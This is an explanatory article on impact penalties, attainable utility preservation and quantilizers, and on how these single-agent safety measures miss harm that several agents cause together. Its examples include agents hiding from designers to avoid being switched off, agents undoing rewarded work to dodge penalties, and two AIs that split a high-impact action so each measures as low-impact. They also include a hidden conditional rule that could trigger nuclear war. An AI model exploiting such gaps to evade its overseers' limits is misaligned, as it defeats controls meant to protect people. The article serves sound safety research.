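# Impact penalties and mild optimization when several agents act together

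## What impact penalties and quantilizers limit for a single agent

Impact penalties and mild optimization are two groups of AI safety methods that aim to keep an AI system from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. An impact penalty reduces the system's reward according to how much its action changes the environment or what the system could still achieve there. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Researchers developed both for a single agent, meaning any system that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a robot or a game-playing program.

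Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give an example of why the number of agents might matter. Robots in a warehouse carry shelves between two locations. Each robot's model is good enough for it to do its own task optimally, but does not include the robots' combined effects on the building. One robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without causing trouble, but when several do so at the same time, they block the corridor and people cannot use it, even though each robot is doing its job well. This is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the agents' tasks did not call for and their rewards do not count. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied the side effects of one agent's actions, and posed the multi-agent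 case as an open question.

### A reward with a penalty attached

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

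The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that it has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step.

They illustrate the problem with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and the shortest path leads through a vase. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect. A designer can't list everything the agent must leave alone, because an action can have more effects than anyone can list. A ban on ever making the starting state unreachable doesn't work either, because it would also ban the omelette, whatever the reward for it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already looked for a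 general concept of "low impact" that would stop even a powerful AI from modifying the world extensively.

The penalty is a more flexible device. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline: the comparison case against which the penalty measures change. The function $d$ measures the deviation between the two states, and β sets the exchange rate between reward and disturbance. With a suitable β the penalty outweighs the little time that the agent saves by walking through the vase, and does not outweigh the reward for the omelette.

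The choice of baseline matters a great deal. The obvious choice is the agent's starting state, which works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, as *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The agent therefore gains by stopping those changes.

The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, avoids this. But it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They built a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a vase towards the end, where it breaks, and rewarded the agent for taking the vase off. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step.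 With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to fix this. It compares the state after the latest action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each action, when the action earns its reward, so it has nothing left to offset. Comparing the states after only one step misses delayed effects, since a vase that the agent places on a conveyor belt is still whole one step later. Both groups of researchers therefore simulate inaction from each of the two states and compare what follows.

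All the inaction baselines depend on doing nothing being a sensible default, but sometimes it is a terrible one. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, where the no-op would lead to a crash at any moment, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

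### Relative reachability

Relative reachability is an impact penalty on making states harder to reach than they would be in the baseline. It starts from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$,

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor for reachability. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, the value is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. If it is a little less than 1, distant states count as less reachable. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $s$ in the state set $S$:

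$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count, so a state that became easier to reach does not offset one that became harder to reach.

To apply the formula to a small example, suppose a room has four squares to stand on and a vase that the agent can break from any of them. A state records the agent's square and whether the vase is whole, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 states. Let $\gamma_r$ be 1. If the agent does nothing, all eight states stay reachable, including the four with a broken vase, since the agent could still break it later. Once the agent breaks the vase, it can never again reach the four states with a whole vase. Each of those states contributes a loss of 1 and the other four contribute 0, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Walking around adds no penalty, because the agent can always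 walk back.

With several vases in the room, breaking $k$ of them leaves a fraction $(1/2)^k$ of the states within reach, so the penalty is $1 - (1/2)^k$. This is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act and so gives one broken vase the same penalty as a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this, and it does, although in this room each further vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before.

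Their experiments were proofs of concept in tiny grids. In one, the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal, and the shortest route wedges the box in a corner. Agents with the simpler measure took that route under every baseline, while agents with relative reachability took the longer way and left the box movable. The test was easier than real use would be, because for each penalty and each grid the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure could have put it into the reward. The exact penalty also requires computing the reachability between all pairs of states, which is infeasible for anything much larger than a grid.

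### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact using goals instead of states. It penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to its task. Turner and colleagues based it on the observation that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor, and the goal that the designers meant but failed to write down is probably among them. If the agent stays able to pursue many goals, it probably stays able to pursue that one too.

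The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward under $R_i$ that the agent could collect by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible for $R_i$. AUP adds up the absolute differences between acting and doing nothing:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$$

Since the size of these values is arbitrary, AUP divides the sum by a scale, for example what the agent could attain after doing nothing, $\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. The agent then maximizes

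$$R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{PENALTY}(s,a) \,/\, \text{SCALE}(s)$$

where λ does the job that β did before. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still states the penalty in this form, with a designated baseline action in place of the no-op.

In the vase example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and there are two auxiliary rewards, one that gives 1 for every step with a whole vase and one that gives 1 for every step with the lamp on. After doing nothing, the agent could collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under each. After breaking the vase, it could collect 0 under the first and still 10 under the second. The penalty is |0 − 10| + |10 − 10| = 10, the scale is 20, and the ratio is 0.5. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the penalty lowers the agent's reward by about 0.34. If a third auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step with a broken vase, breaking the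 vase at once yields 10 under that reward and waiting one step first yields 9, so the penalty rises by 1, to 11.

That last term looks odd, since it penalizes the agent for getting better at something, but it matters when doing nothing would lead the designers to switch the agent off. An agent that hides from them can attain more under nearly every auxiliary reward than a switched-off one, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Taking the absolute value penalizes the gains too. In five small gridworlds, AUP with the stepwise baseline and a perfect model of the environment got the best outcome every time. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed in two, because it interfered with the off-switch in one and put the vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their baseline and absolute value, so the result is stronger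 evidence for those two choices than for measuring attainable goals instead of reachable states. They drew their auxiliary rewards at random, and in one of the grids five were enough.

How much disturbance can such an agent still cause? A short derivation gives an answer, on the assumption that the agent maximizes its penalized reward exactly. Write $G(\pi)$ for the expected discounted task reward of a policy π and $P(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of its scaled penalties. A policy of always doing nothing has a penalty of zero. The agent's own policy is the best there is, so it must do at least as well:

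$$G(\pi) - \lambda P(\pi) \ge G(\varnothing), \quad \text{hence} \quad P(\pi) \le \frac{G(\pi) - G(\varnothing)}{\lambda}$$

If the task is worth at most 1 more than doing nothing and λ is 0.67, the total penalty cannot exceed about 1.5. This limit covers only disturbance that changes the auxiliary values, and it rises in proportion to the reward at stake. A designer cannot always make the limit low enough by raising λ. In the gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never went to its goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and eliminated everything the agent could attain under the auxiliary rewards.

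Those grids had a few dozen states each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earned reward for making grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells, like the vase, were something the agent could damage without losing reward. The researchers used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a network that had learned from random exploration to compress what the agent saw into one number. They also dropped the scaling and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary set.

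The researchers compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty. On the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% of PPO's side effects. On a harder one, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% and earned 11% more reward. It caused 63% in a third task, where it earned less reward than PPO, and about three quarters in the fourth. In those last two tasks, a crude penalty on every cell that differed from the start led to fewer side effects than AUP but also less reward. More auxiliary rewards made the results worse. With eight, the agent earned almost nothing, which surprised the researchers. They tested the agents in the same levels they had trained them in, so the figures show that the method can work at that size but are little evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

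### Quantilizers

An agent with an impact penalty still looks for the best action, but the penalty changes which action counts as best. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, does not look for the best action. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that is meant to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The strategy with the highest expected winnings may be one that no trader would ever try.

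The quantilizer needs a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws one of these at random. With $q = 0.1$ it draws from the top tenth. With $q = 1$ it imitates $D$, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions in $D$.

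Its guarantee takes two lines. Let $Q_q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, and let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

The first line holds because the quantilizer discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by $q$ so that they sum to 1. (The action at the cut-off may get less than this, but never more.) *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the first line as a lemma. The second line follows from multiplying the first by the cost and summing, which requires the cost to be non-negative. The probability ratio, which is how many times likelier the agent makes an outcome than the base distribution does, is therefore at most $1/q$, and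 any expected cost can grow by at most the same factor.

With $q = 0.1$, a quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to take a disastrous action as the people whose behavior it samples from. Suppose those people do something disastrous once in a thousand choices and, in the worst case, all the disastrous actions rank at the very top. A maximizer then picks a disastrous action every time, while the 0.1-quantilizer picks one at most once in a hundred choices. At $q = 0.001$ the protection is gone, because disastrous actions fill the entire top fraction. The bound holds without anyone having to specify or measure the disaster, and impact penalties have no equivalent guarantee. However, as Krakovna and colleagues remark, quantilization offers no way to quantify side effects.

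How useful the bound is depends on the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer is safe in this sense if ten times the expected harm from human-like behaviour would be acceptable. If people routinely do something harmful that the utility function happens to reward, the quantilizer may do it up to ten times as often.

The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the sign of the cost. Carey treats what the designer cares about as the stated reward plus a hidden part. If the hidden part can only do harm, and the human demonstrations lose at most $k$ through it on average, the quantilizer loses at most $k/q$. *When to use quantilization* adds that, for any fixed cap on the probability ratio, no other strategy gets more expected utility. If the hidden part can do unlimited good as well as unlimited harm, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. The quantilizer loses its guarantee for every $q$ below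 1 because it may have discarded the actions that provided the benefit. If the hidden harm has a known maximum, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright optimization.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks and games with a deliberately wrong reward. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the optimizer leaned and fell over. Quantilizers did better than optimizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only with the hopper. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee only limits the loss, so a quantilizer can meet it without doing better than the people it imitates.

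In tasks with many steps, the quantilizer has to draw a whole policy rather than a single move, which is how Carey reads the definition for these tests. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for MDPs and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, assuming that costs are independent. Ordinary quantilizers were known from the start to behave poorly in repeated games, a finding by Taylor that MIRI reports.

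### Joint actions and joint policies

Each limit described so far applies to a single agent's actions. AUP and the stepwise baseline compare what happens when the agent acts with what would happen if it did nothing. A quantilizer samples from a distribution over its own actions, and the factor $1/q$ applies to those actions.

With several agents, what happens next depends on the joint action, which is the list of every agent's action at one time step. If three robots have five actions each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint actions. The joint policy is the list of all the agents' policies, $\vec{\pi} = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k)$ for $k$ agents. In the warehouse, one joint action is "the first robot enters the corridor with a large shelf and so does the second". Together the two robots block the corridor, though either alone would leave room to pass. Each robot could have a correct impact penalty,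 or sample its routes from the best tenth of those that careful human drivers take, and stay strictly within its own limit. Does the joint policy then satisfy any limit, and if so, how much weaker is that limit than each robot's own?

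## Why penalizing each agent separately can miss harm they cause together

An impact penalty compares acting with doing nothing. If other agents act at the same time, the designer also has to decide what those agents do in the comparison. The single-agent definitions do not specify this, and the answer often depends on how the designer modeled the surroundings. If a robot's model contains only the robot itself, every other robot in effect stands still. Rustagi and Saisubramanian report that some earlier work on side effects treats other agents as part of the environment. In such a model, the other agents continue what they were doing.

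### Two comparisons for one joint action

Suppose two agents move at the same time, and let $h(a_1, a_2)$ be the size of the harm that their joint action causes, with $h(\varnothing, \varnothing) = 0$. The first agent's penalty could be either of these:

$$\text{idle comparison:} \quad h(a_1, \varnothing) - h(\varnothing, \varnothing)$$

$$\text{actual comparison:} \quad h(a_1, a_2) - h(\varnothing, a_2)$$

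The idle comparison assumes that the other agent does nothing. The actual comparison keeps the other agent's action as it is and changes only the first agent's. The calculations with $h$ below follow from these two definitions and are not published results.

Two agents can cause two kinds of harm together, each of size 10 in this example. The first requires both agents, as when two robots each carry a large shelf into a corridor with room for only one. Either agent alone could cause the second, as when two robots each leave a shelf in front of the same fire door. The second kind is called overdetermined harm, meaning that it would still happen if any one of the agents causing it had held back.

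| | Idle comparison | Actual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The harm needs both agents | 0 − 0 = 0 for each agent | 10 − 0 = 10 for each agent |
| Either agent alone suffices | 10 − 0 = 10 for each agent | 10 − 10 = 0 for each agent |

Each comparison misses one of the two harms completely. In the other two cases, the agents' penalties total 20 for a harm of 10. This overcounting is usually the less serious mistake, although it could make the agents give up useful work.

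Several publications deal with harm that the idle comparison misses. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume such harm in their problem setup, where an agent acting alone causes negligible side effects or none. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study AI agents that run programs and can send one another messages. They call an agent safe in isolation if it never runs a dangerous program on any input when it is the only agent, and they conclude that agents with this property can still be unsafe together. For example, an agent might run a dangerous program only after receiving a certain message, which nobody sends when it is alone.

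Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to three capabilities. One agent has the first, another has the second, and a forbidden third becomes available only to someone who has both. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that computer security has dealt with combined privileges for decades. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, drawn from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. This figure includes joint requirements of any kind, so it does not measure how often joint *harm* occurs. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

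Comparing against what the other agents actually did also fails in a published measure. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) score how much one moving agent restricts another. They count the accelerations the affected agent could choose without a collision, then count again with the first agent making its expected move, such as keeping its speed and direction, while everyone else does what they actually did. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path scores 0.3 because it removes 30% of the pedestrian's options. In another case, two agents accelerate from a standstill towards a third standing between them. The third agent has no safe option left, yet the other two each score 0, because if either had stayed put, the other would still have hit it. George and colleagues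 present this as a limit of their measure, which they designed for individuals, and refer readers to research on group responsibility.

Lawyers are familiar with this difficulty. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) quotes a 1985 definition by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which causation is overdetermined if something else would have been enough to produce the injury without the act in question. The act either took effect first, pre-empting the other cause, or combined with it.

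*Counterfactual harm* (2022) offers a fairly neat solution to pre-emption. In one of its examples, Alice robs Bob, but Eve would have robbed him if Alice had not. In a simple comparison, Alice made no difference to Bob. The proposed measure leaves out the effect of Alice's action on whether Eve robs Bob, so Bob's loss counts as harm by Alice. This does not help with the fire door. Unlike Eve, who never robbed Bob, both robots actually left a shelf there, so holding the other robot's behaviour fixed gives the same comparison as before and a penalty of 0.

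An impact penalty is meant to prevent harm, but if both robots receive a penalty of 0, neither has a reason to leave its shelf elsewhere. The 0 may still be fair as a judgment of blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) starts from how much likelier an outcome is under one action than under another, and remarks that we can hardly blame someone for an outcome that they do not believe they can affect. By that standard 0 is fair, because neither robot could have kept the door clear by itself.

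### Three robots in a corridor

A designer could calculate both comparisons and penalize each agent by the larger result. With two agents, the penalties then add up to at least the whole harm. The first agent's penalty is at least $h(a_1, \varnothing)$, its result when the second agent is idle. The second agent's penalty is at least $h(a_1, a_2) - h(a_1, \varnothing)$, its result given the first agent's actual action. These two amounts add up to $h(a_1, a_2)$, the whole harm.

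Penalizing each agent separately can fail when there are three agents. Suppose three robots enter a corridor at the same moment, each carrying a large shelf. One robot would leave room for people to pass, but any two would block the corridor, causing a harm of 10. A third robot makes this no worse, so keeping any one of the three out would not reduce the harm.

- Under the idle comparison, each robot's charge is the harm with that robot alone in the corridor minus the harm with nobody there: 0 − 0 = 0.
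- Under the actual comparison, it is the harm with three robots minus the harm with the other two: 10 − 10 = 0.

People cannot use the corridor, yet every robot's penalty is zero under both comparisons. Taking the larger of the two penalties, their sum or any weighted average also gives zero.

The same holds for larger groups. Suppose $n$ agents act and any $m$ of them are enough to cause the harm. The idle comparison penalizes them only if $m = 1$, and the actual comparison only if $m = n$, so neither penalizes them when $1 < m < n$. For example, if it takes five robots from a fleet of 20 to cause a blockage, neither comparison penalizes them when six or more take part. Two-agent examples are somewhat misleading because they have no such intermediate cases.

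The charges also affect what the robots choose to do. Suppose entering the corridor is worth 1 to each robot, minus its charge. The charge is always 0 under the idle comparison, so all three go in. Under the actual comparison, the charge depends on what each robot expects the others to do. A robot that expects the other two to enter also expects no charge for joining them, so having all three inside is stable, meaning that no robot gains by changing only its own decision. Having one robot inside and two outside is also stable, because the next to enter would be charged 10. Since both outcomes are stable, the penalty does not determine whether the robots leave the corridor open or block it.

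If the robots enter one after another, the first adds no harm, the second adds 10 and the third adds nothing. When acting later never increases the harm an agent adds, whatever the order, the idle charges add up to at least the whole harm. When acting later never reduces the harm an agent adds, again whatever the order, the actual charges add up to at least the whole harm. In the corridor the added harm first rises and then falls, so neither guarantee applies.

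Even where one comparison is reliable, the other can be very inaccurate. In the room with the vases, relative reachability gave a penalty of $1 - (1/2)^k$ for breaking $k$ of them. If ten robots in that room each break one of ten vases at the same moment, the fraction of states that the group can no longer reach is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.999. The idle comparison gives each robot a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 5. Under the actual comparison, the other nine vases are broken in any case, so each robot's penalty is only $(1/2)^9 - (1/2)^{10}$, about 0.001, and the ten penalties total about 0.01 even though the robots break every vase.

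### Charging agents in turn

There is a way to make the charges add up to the harm, which is to let the agents move one at a time and measure each change from the state that the previous agent actually left. Let $s_0$ be the state before anyone moves and $s_i$ the state after the $i$-th move, and now write $h(s)$ for the harm present in a state. Suppose for the moment that doing nothing leaves $h$ unchanged. The charge for the $i$-th move is then

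$$c_i = h(s_i) - h(s_{i-1})$$

and when the charges are added up, everything between the first state and the last cancels:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = h(s_n) - h(s_0)$$

In the corridor, the penalties are 0, 10 and 0, for a total of 10. For the ten vases, they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 0.999. These penalties use the stepwise inaction baseline from the single-agent case, with the current state including the moves other agents have already finished.

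If no move may have a charge above some limit $e$, the total is limited too:

$$h(s_n) - h(s_0) \le n \cdot e$$

With three robots and $e = 3$, the total harm cannot exceed 9. Blocking the corridor causes a harm of 10 all at once, so the second and third robots have to stay out.

The bound requires a limit on the impact measured for each move, and subtracting a penalty from the reward sets that limit only indirectly. The single-agent limit, the reward at stake divided by λ, applies here to each move, so $e$ is the largest reward at stake in any one move, divided by λ. If λ = 1 and the reward for getting through the corridor is 12, the second robot goes in despite a penalty of 10, and the third then follows without a penalty.

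Here $n$ is the number of moves, not agents, so if three robots take a hundred turns each, the bound becomes $300e$. To keep the total harm below some limit, a designer has to know roughly how many moves there will be and set $e$ to the limit divided by that number. A very small $e$ rules out sudden harms such as the blocked corridor, but it still allows slow ones, such as a floor that each passing robot scratches a little.

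Some penalties use the absolute size of a change, and others, such as relative reachability, count only losses. The bound still holds for these, since the overall change cannot be larger than the sum of the sizes of its steps. But the agents' penalties may add up to more than the whole change. If one robot pushes a box aside and the next pushes it back, both may incur penalties even though nothing is different at the end.

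The condition that doing nothing leaves $h$ unchanged is harder to satisfy. Strictly, the stepwise baseline is the state after an idle turn, $s_{i-1}^{\varnothing}$, and not the state before the turn. Written out in full, the charges add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = h(s_n) - h(s_0) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ h(s_{i-1}^{\varnothing}) - h(s_{i-1}) \right]$$

where the last sum is all the harm that would have arrived by itself during each turn. Suppose a tap is running and adds 1 unit of water damage per turn. After 30 turns in which every robot leaves the tap alone, the damage is 30 and the charges are all 0. A robot that opened the tap itself pays for the first unit only, since from the next turn on the water counts as something that would have happened anyway. Simulating inaction further into the future, as in the single-agent methods, would charge that robot for the later damage as well. But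 the simulation then has to assume something about what the other robots do in the meantime, and the choice between the idle and the actual comparison comes back.

### What taking turns costs

Taking turns requires an order, and agents that would otherwise work at the same time have to wait. This may be acceptable in a warehouse with a central schedule, but it is not on a road. George and colleagues assume in their traffic cases that everyone chooses at the same moment.

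A designer could let the agents move simultaneously but calculate their penalties as if they had moved in a fixed order. The penalties would still add up to the total. However, the second agent's penalty would then depend on what the first agent is doing at the same moment, which the second agent can't know when it has to decide.

This is a problem of observation, and it can arise even when the agents take turns. To predict its own penalty, each agent has to know the current state well enough, including any changes the others have just made. Suppose the robots enter the corridor from different ends and cannot see each other. Each assumes the corridor is empty and expects a penalty of 0, as in the idle comparison, so all three go in. A central monitor could calculate the correct penalties afterwards, but by then the corridor is blocked.

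The penalties also depend on the order in which the agents act. In the corridor, the second robot receives a penalty of 10 and the other two receive none, although all three did the same thing. If a harm requires two agents, the later one receives the whole penalty, so each has a reason to act first. If either agent alone can cause the harm, the earlier one does, so each has a reason to wait until the damage is done. Averaging over all six orders would give each of the three robots a penalty of 10/3. This is its Shapley value, one of several ways to divide a joint penalty among cooperating agents.

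For language models, the agents' order may change their behaviour as well as their penalties. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that when such models deliberate one after another, the result varies dramatically with their order, and early judgments spread whether or not they are correct. The paper is about group decisions, not side effects, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that imposing an order for the sake of the penalty may change the agents' joint policy.

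### Two low-impact AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein found a use for the gap that the idle comparison leaves. A low-impact AI may refuse to do anything important, even when people want it to. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, given the right coordinates. Saving the planet would be an enormous impact, so a single low-impact AI would not aim the laser.

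Their design splits the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Each starts up when it receives a signal, which has a tiny chance of failing and leaving the AI off. Alice is indifferent, or nearly so, to how the world turns out if Bob is on. For the case where Bob is off, she aims to give the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact. Bob has the same aims for the case where Alice is off, but with the y-coordinate.

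Alice therefore reasons only about worlds without Bob. In those worlds nobody supplies a correct y-coordinate, so the laser misses no matter what she does, and giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob concludes the same about the y-coordinate. But both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

Alice doesn't need false beliefs for this to work. She can be nearly certain that Bob is on, because the design changes only which worlds count in her decision. The paper cites Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* for this technique. The post is about making an AI behave as if an event had a different probability, since actually giving it false beliefs could be dangerous. In an earlier version of the asteroid example, from Armstrong's post *High impact from low impact*, each AI instead assumes that the other's output signal gets scrambled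 on the way.

Deflecting the asteroid requires both AIs, and each one uses the idle comparison, so it calculates an impact of about 0. Under the actual comparison, each AI would have to count the whole rescue as its own impact, because with the other coordinate already in place, its own coordinate determines whether the laser hits, and so neither AI would give its coordinate.

The same reasoning applies when the combined effect is harmful. Two AIs that each supply half of what it takes to shut down a power grid would pass the same test. In the asteroid case, the designers chose the combined effect and divided it up on purpose. But when different companies build the agents, or the agents' tasks happen to fit together badly, nobody has checked the combined effect.

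Testing Alice's impact only in worlds where Bob is off creates a second danger, which Armstrong's *High impact from low impact continued* describes as a critical flaw. Alice could satisfy her goal by building a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The paper gives a starker example, in which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. That rule counts as low impact because Alice cares only about worlds where Bob is off, even though he is almost certainly on. Armstrong tentatively proposed allowing only outputs from which even a superintelligent observer could not tell that it had mattered whether Bob was on or off. He said that the idea still had holes, and the paper finds no easy way to separate artificial rules of this kind from natural ones.

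A commenter on the earlier post raised a related objection. The asteroid hits in the worlds that count for Alice, so she has no reason to avoid harm that would only appear afterward. For example, she could run a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, as long as no investor wanted their money back before the impact.

The design also stops working once the AIs can observe each other. If Alice and Bob are robots that meet, as warehouse robots often do, each has to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to invent complicated explanations for the contradiction, and call the resulting behaviour undefined.

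Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that a series of low-impact AIs could also have a large impact unintentionally, through their individual decisions, even if no single AI does. They list this risk among the known issues at the end of their paper and suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or the outputs of the others. They call this a patch for one particular issue, not a proof that there are no more. The patch probably helps against deliberate combinations, because an AI that disregards the others' outputs gains nothing by planning around them. It is less convincing against accidental ones, because the same kind of indifference lets Alice and Bob have a large effect together. If each of the three robots disregards the other two, each expects a penalty of 0 for entering the corridor, and they block it.

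## How relative reachability and AUP behave when other agents respond

The comparisons so far cover single moves, or short series of moves, by agents whose behaviour stays the same. Over a longer period, other agents react to what the first one does, and some of them learn. Relative reachability and AUP both use an MDP for one agent, so everything the other agents do is part of its transition function, like the movement of a conveyor belt. The examples below with a fluid tank, a lamp and a cracked pipe are derived from the two formulas and are not published results.

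### Who has to be able to restore a state

Reachability takes the maximum over the agent's own policies, assuming everyone else acts as the agent's model predicts. A state therefore counts as reachable if the agent could get there with the help its model predicts. If a robot breaks a window and its model includes a glazier who replaces broken windows, the states with a whole window stay reachable. With a reachability discount of 1, the robot gets no penalty for breaking the window, which is reasonable as long as the glazier really comes.

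Suppose two robots draw hydraulic fluid from a shared tank, one litre at a time. The tank holds 10 litres and neither robot can refill it. If the state is the fluid level, there are eleven states, from 0 to 10. With a correct model, each litre makes one level permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Now suppose each robot models the other as filling the tank to the top whenever it runs empty. In this model, a robot can reach any level from any other by emptying the tank, waiting for the refill and drawing fluid again. Drawing a litre therefore makes no level unreachable and has a penalty of 0. Both robots draw a litre at every step, the tank is empty after five steps, and each waits for the other to fill it.

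A reachability discount below 1 helps only a little. In the mistaken model, it takes ten steps to return to the level before the last litre. With a discount of 0.99, that level loses $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$ of its reachability. The penalty is 0.096/11, or about 0.009, which is roughly a tenth of what it should be.

A robot could easily acquire such a model. In the gridworld experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent estimates reachability from its own experience. At first it treats all states as unreachable from one another, and each transition it observes adds paths. The method assumes a deterministic environment and never removes a path. If someone refilled the tank once during training, the agent would still count a full tank as reachable after that person left.

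A designer could define reachability differently, but each alternative has its own problem. One option is to assume that the other agents stand still. The glazier's repairs then don't count towards reachability, but a robot can also ruin anything that takes two agents to use without being penalized. For example, if it takes two robots to lift a table, neither could move it alone, so a robot that bolts it to the floor incurs no penalty.

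Another option is to take the maximum over joint policies, so that a state counts as reachable if all the agents could reach it by cooperating. This handles both the table and the tank, but it relies on cooperation that perhaps nobody has arranged.

Assuming that the other agents do their worst can weaken the penalty, even though it seems to be the most cautious option. The assumption lowers reachability in the baseline too, so the agent's action can reduce it by less. In the room with four squares and a vase, breaking the vase had a penalty of 0.5. Suppose a second agent could smash the vase at the next step. In the worst case, the only state with a whole vase that the first agent can count on is the one it is already in. Breaking the vase then loses only one of the eight states, and the penalty drops to 0.125.

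### Attainable values while others learn

AUP has a similar dependence on other agents, because what the agent could attain under an auxiliary reward depends on what they do. Suppose an agent unplugs a lamp to free a socket and cannot plug it back in. A colleague does so with probability $p$ at each later step. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step with the lamp on, and the discount factor is 0.9. Doing nothing is worth 10. The value $V$ of unplugging the lamp satisfies

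$$V = 0.9\,[\,10p + (1-p)V\,]$$

and the penalty, before scaling, is

$$|V - 10| = \frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

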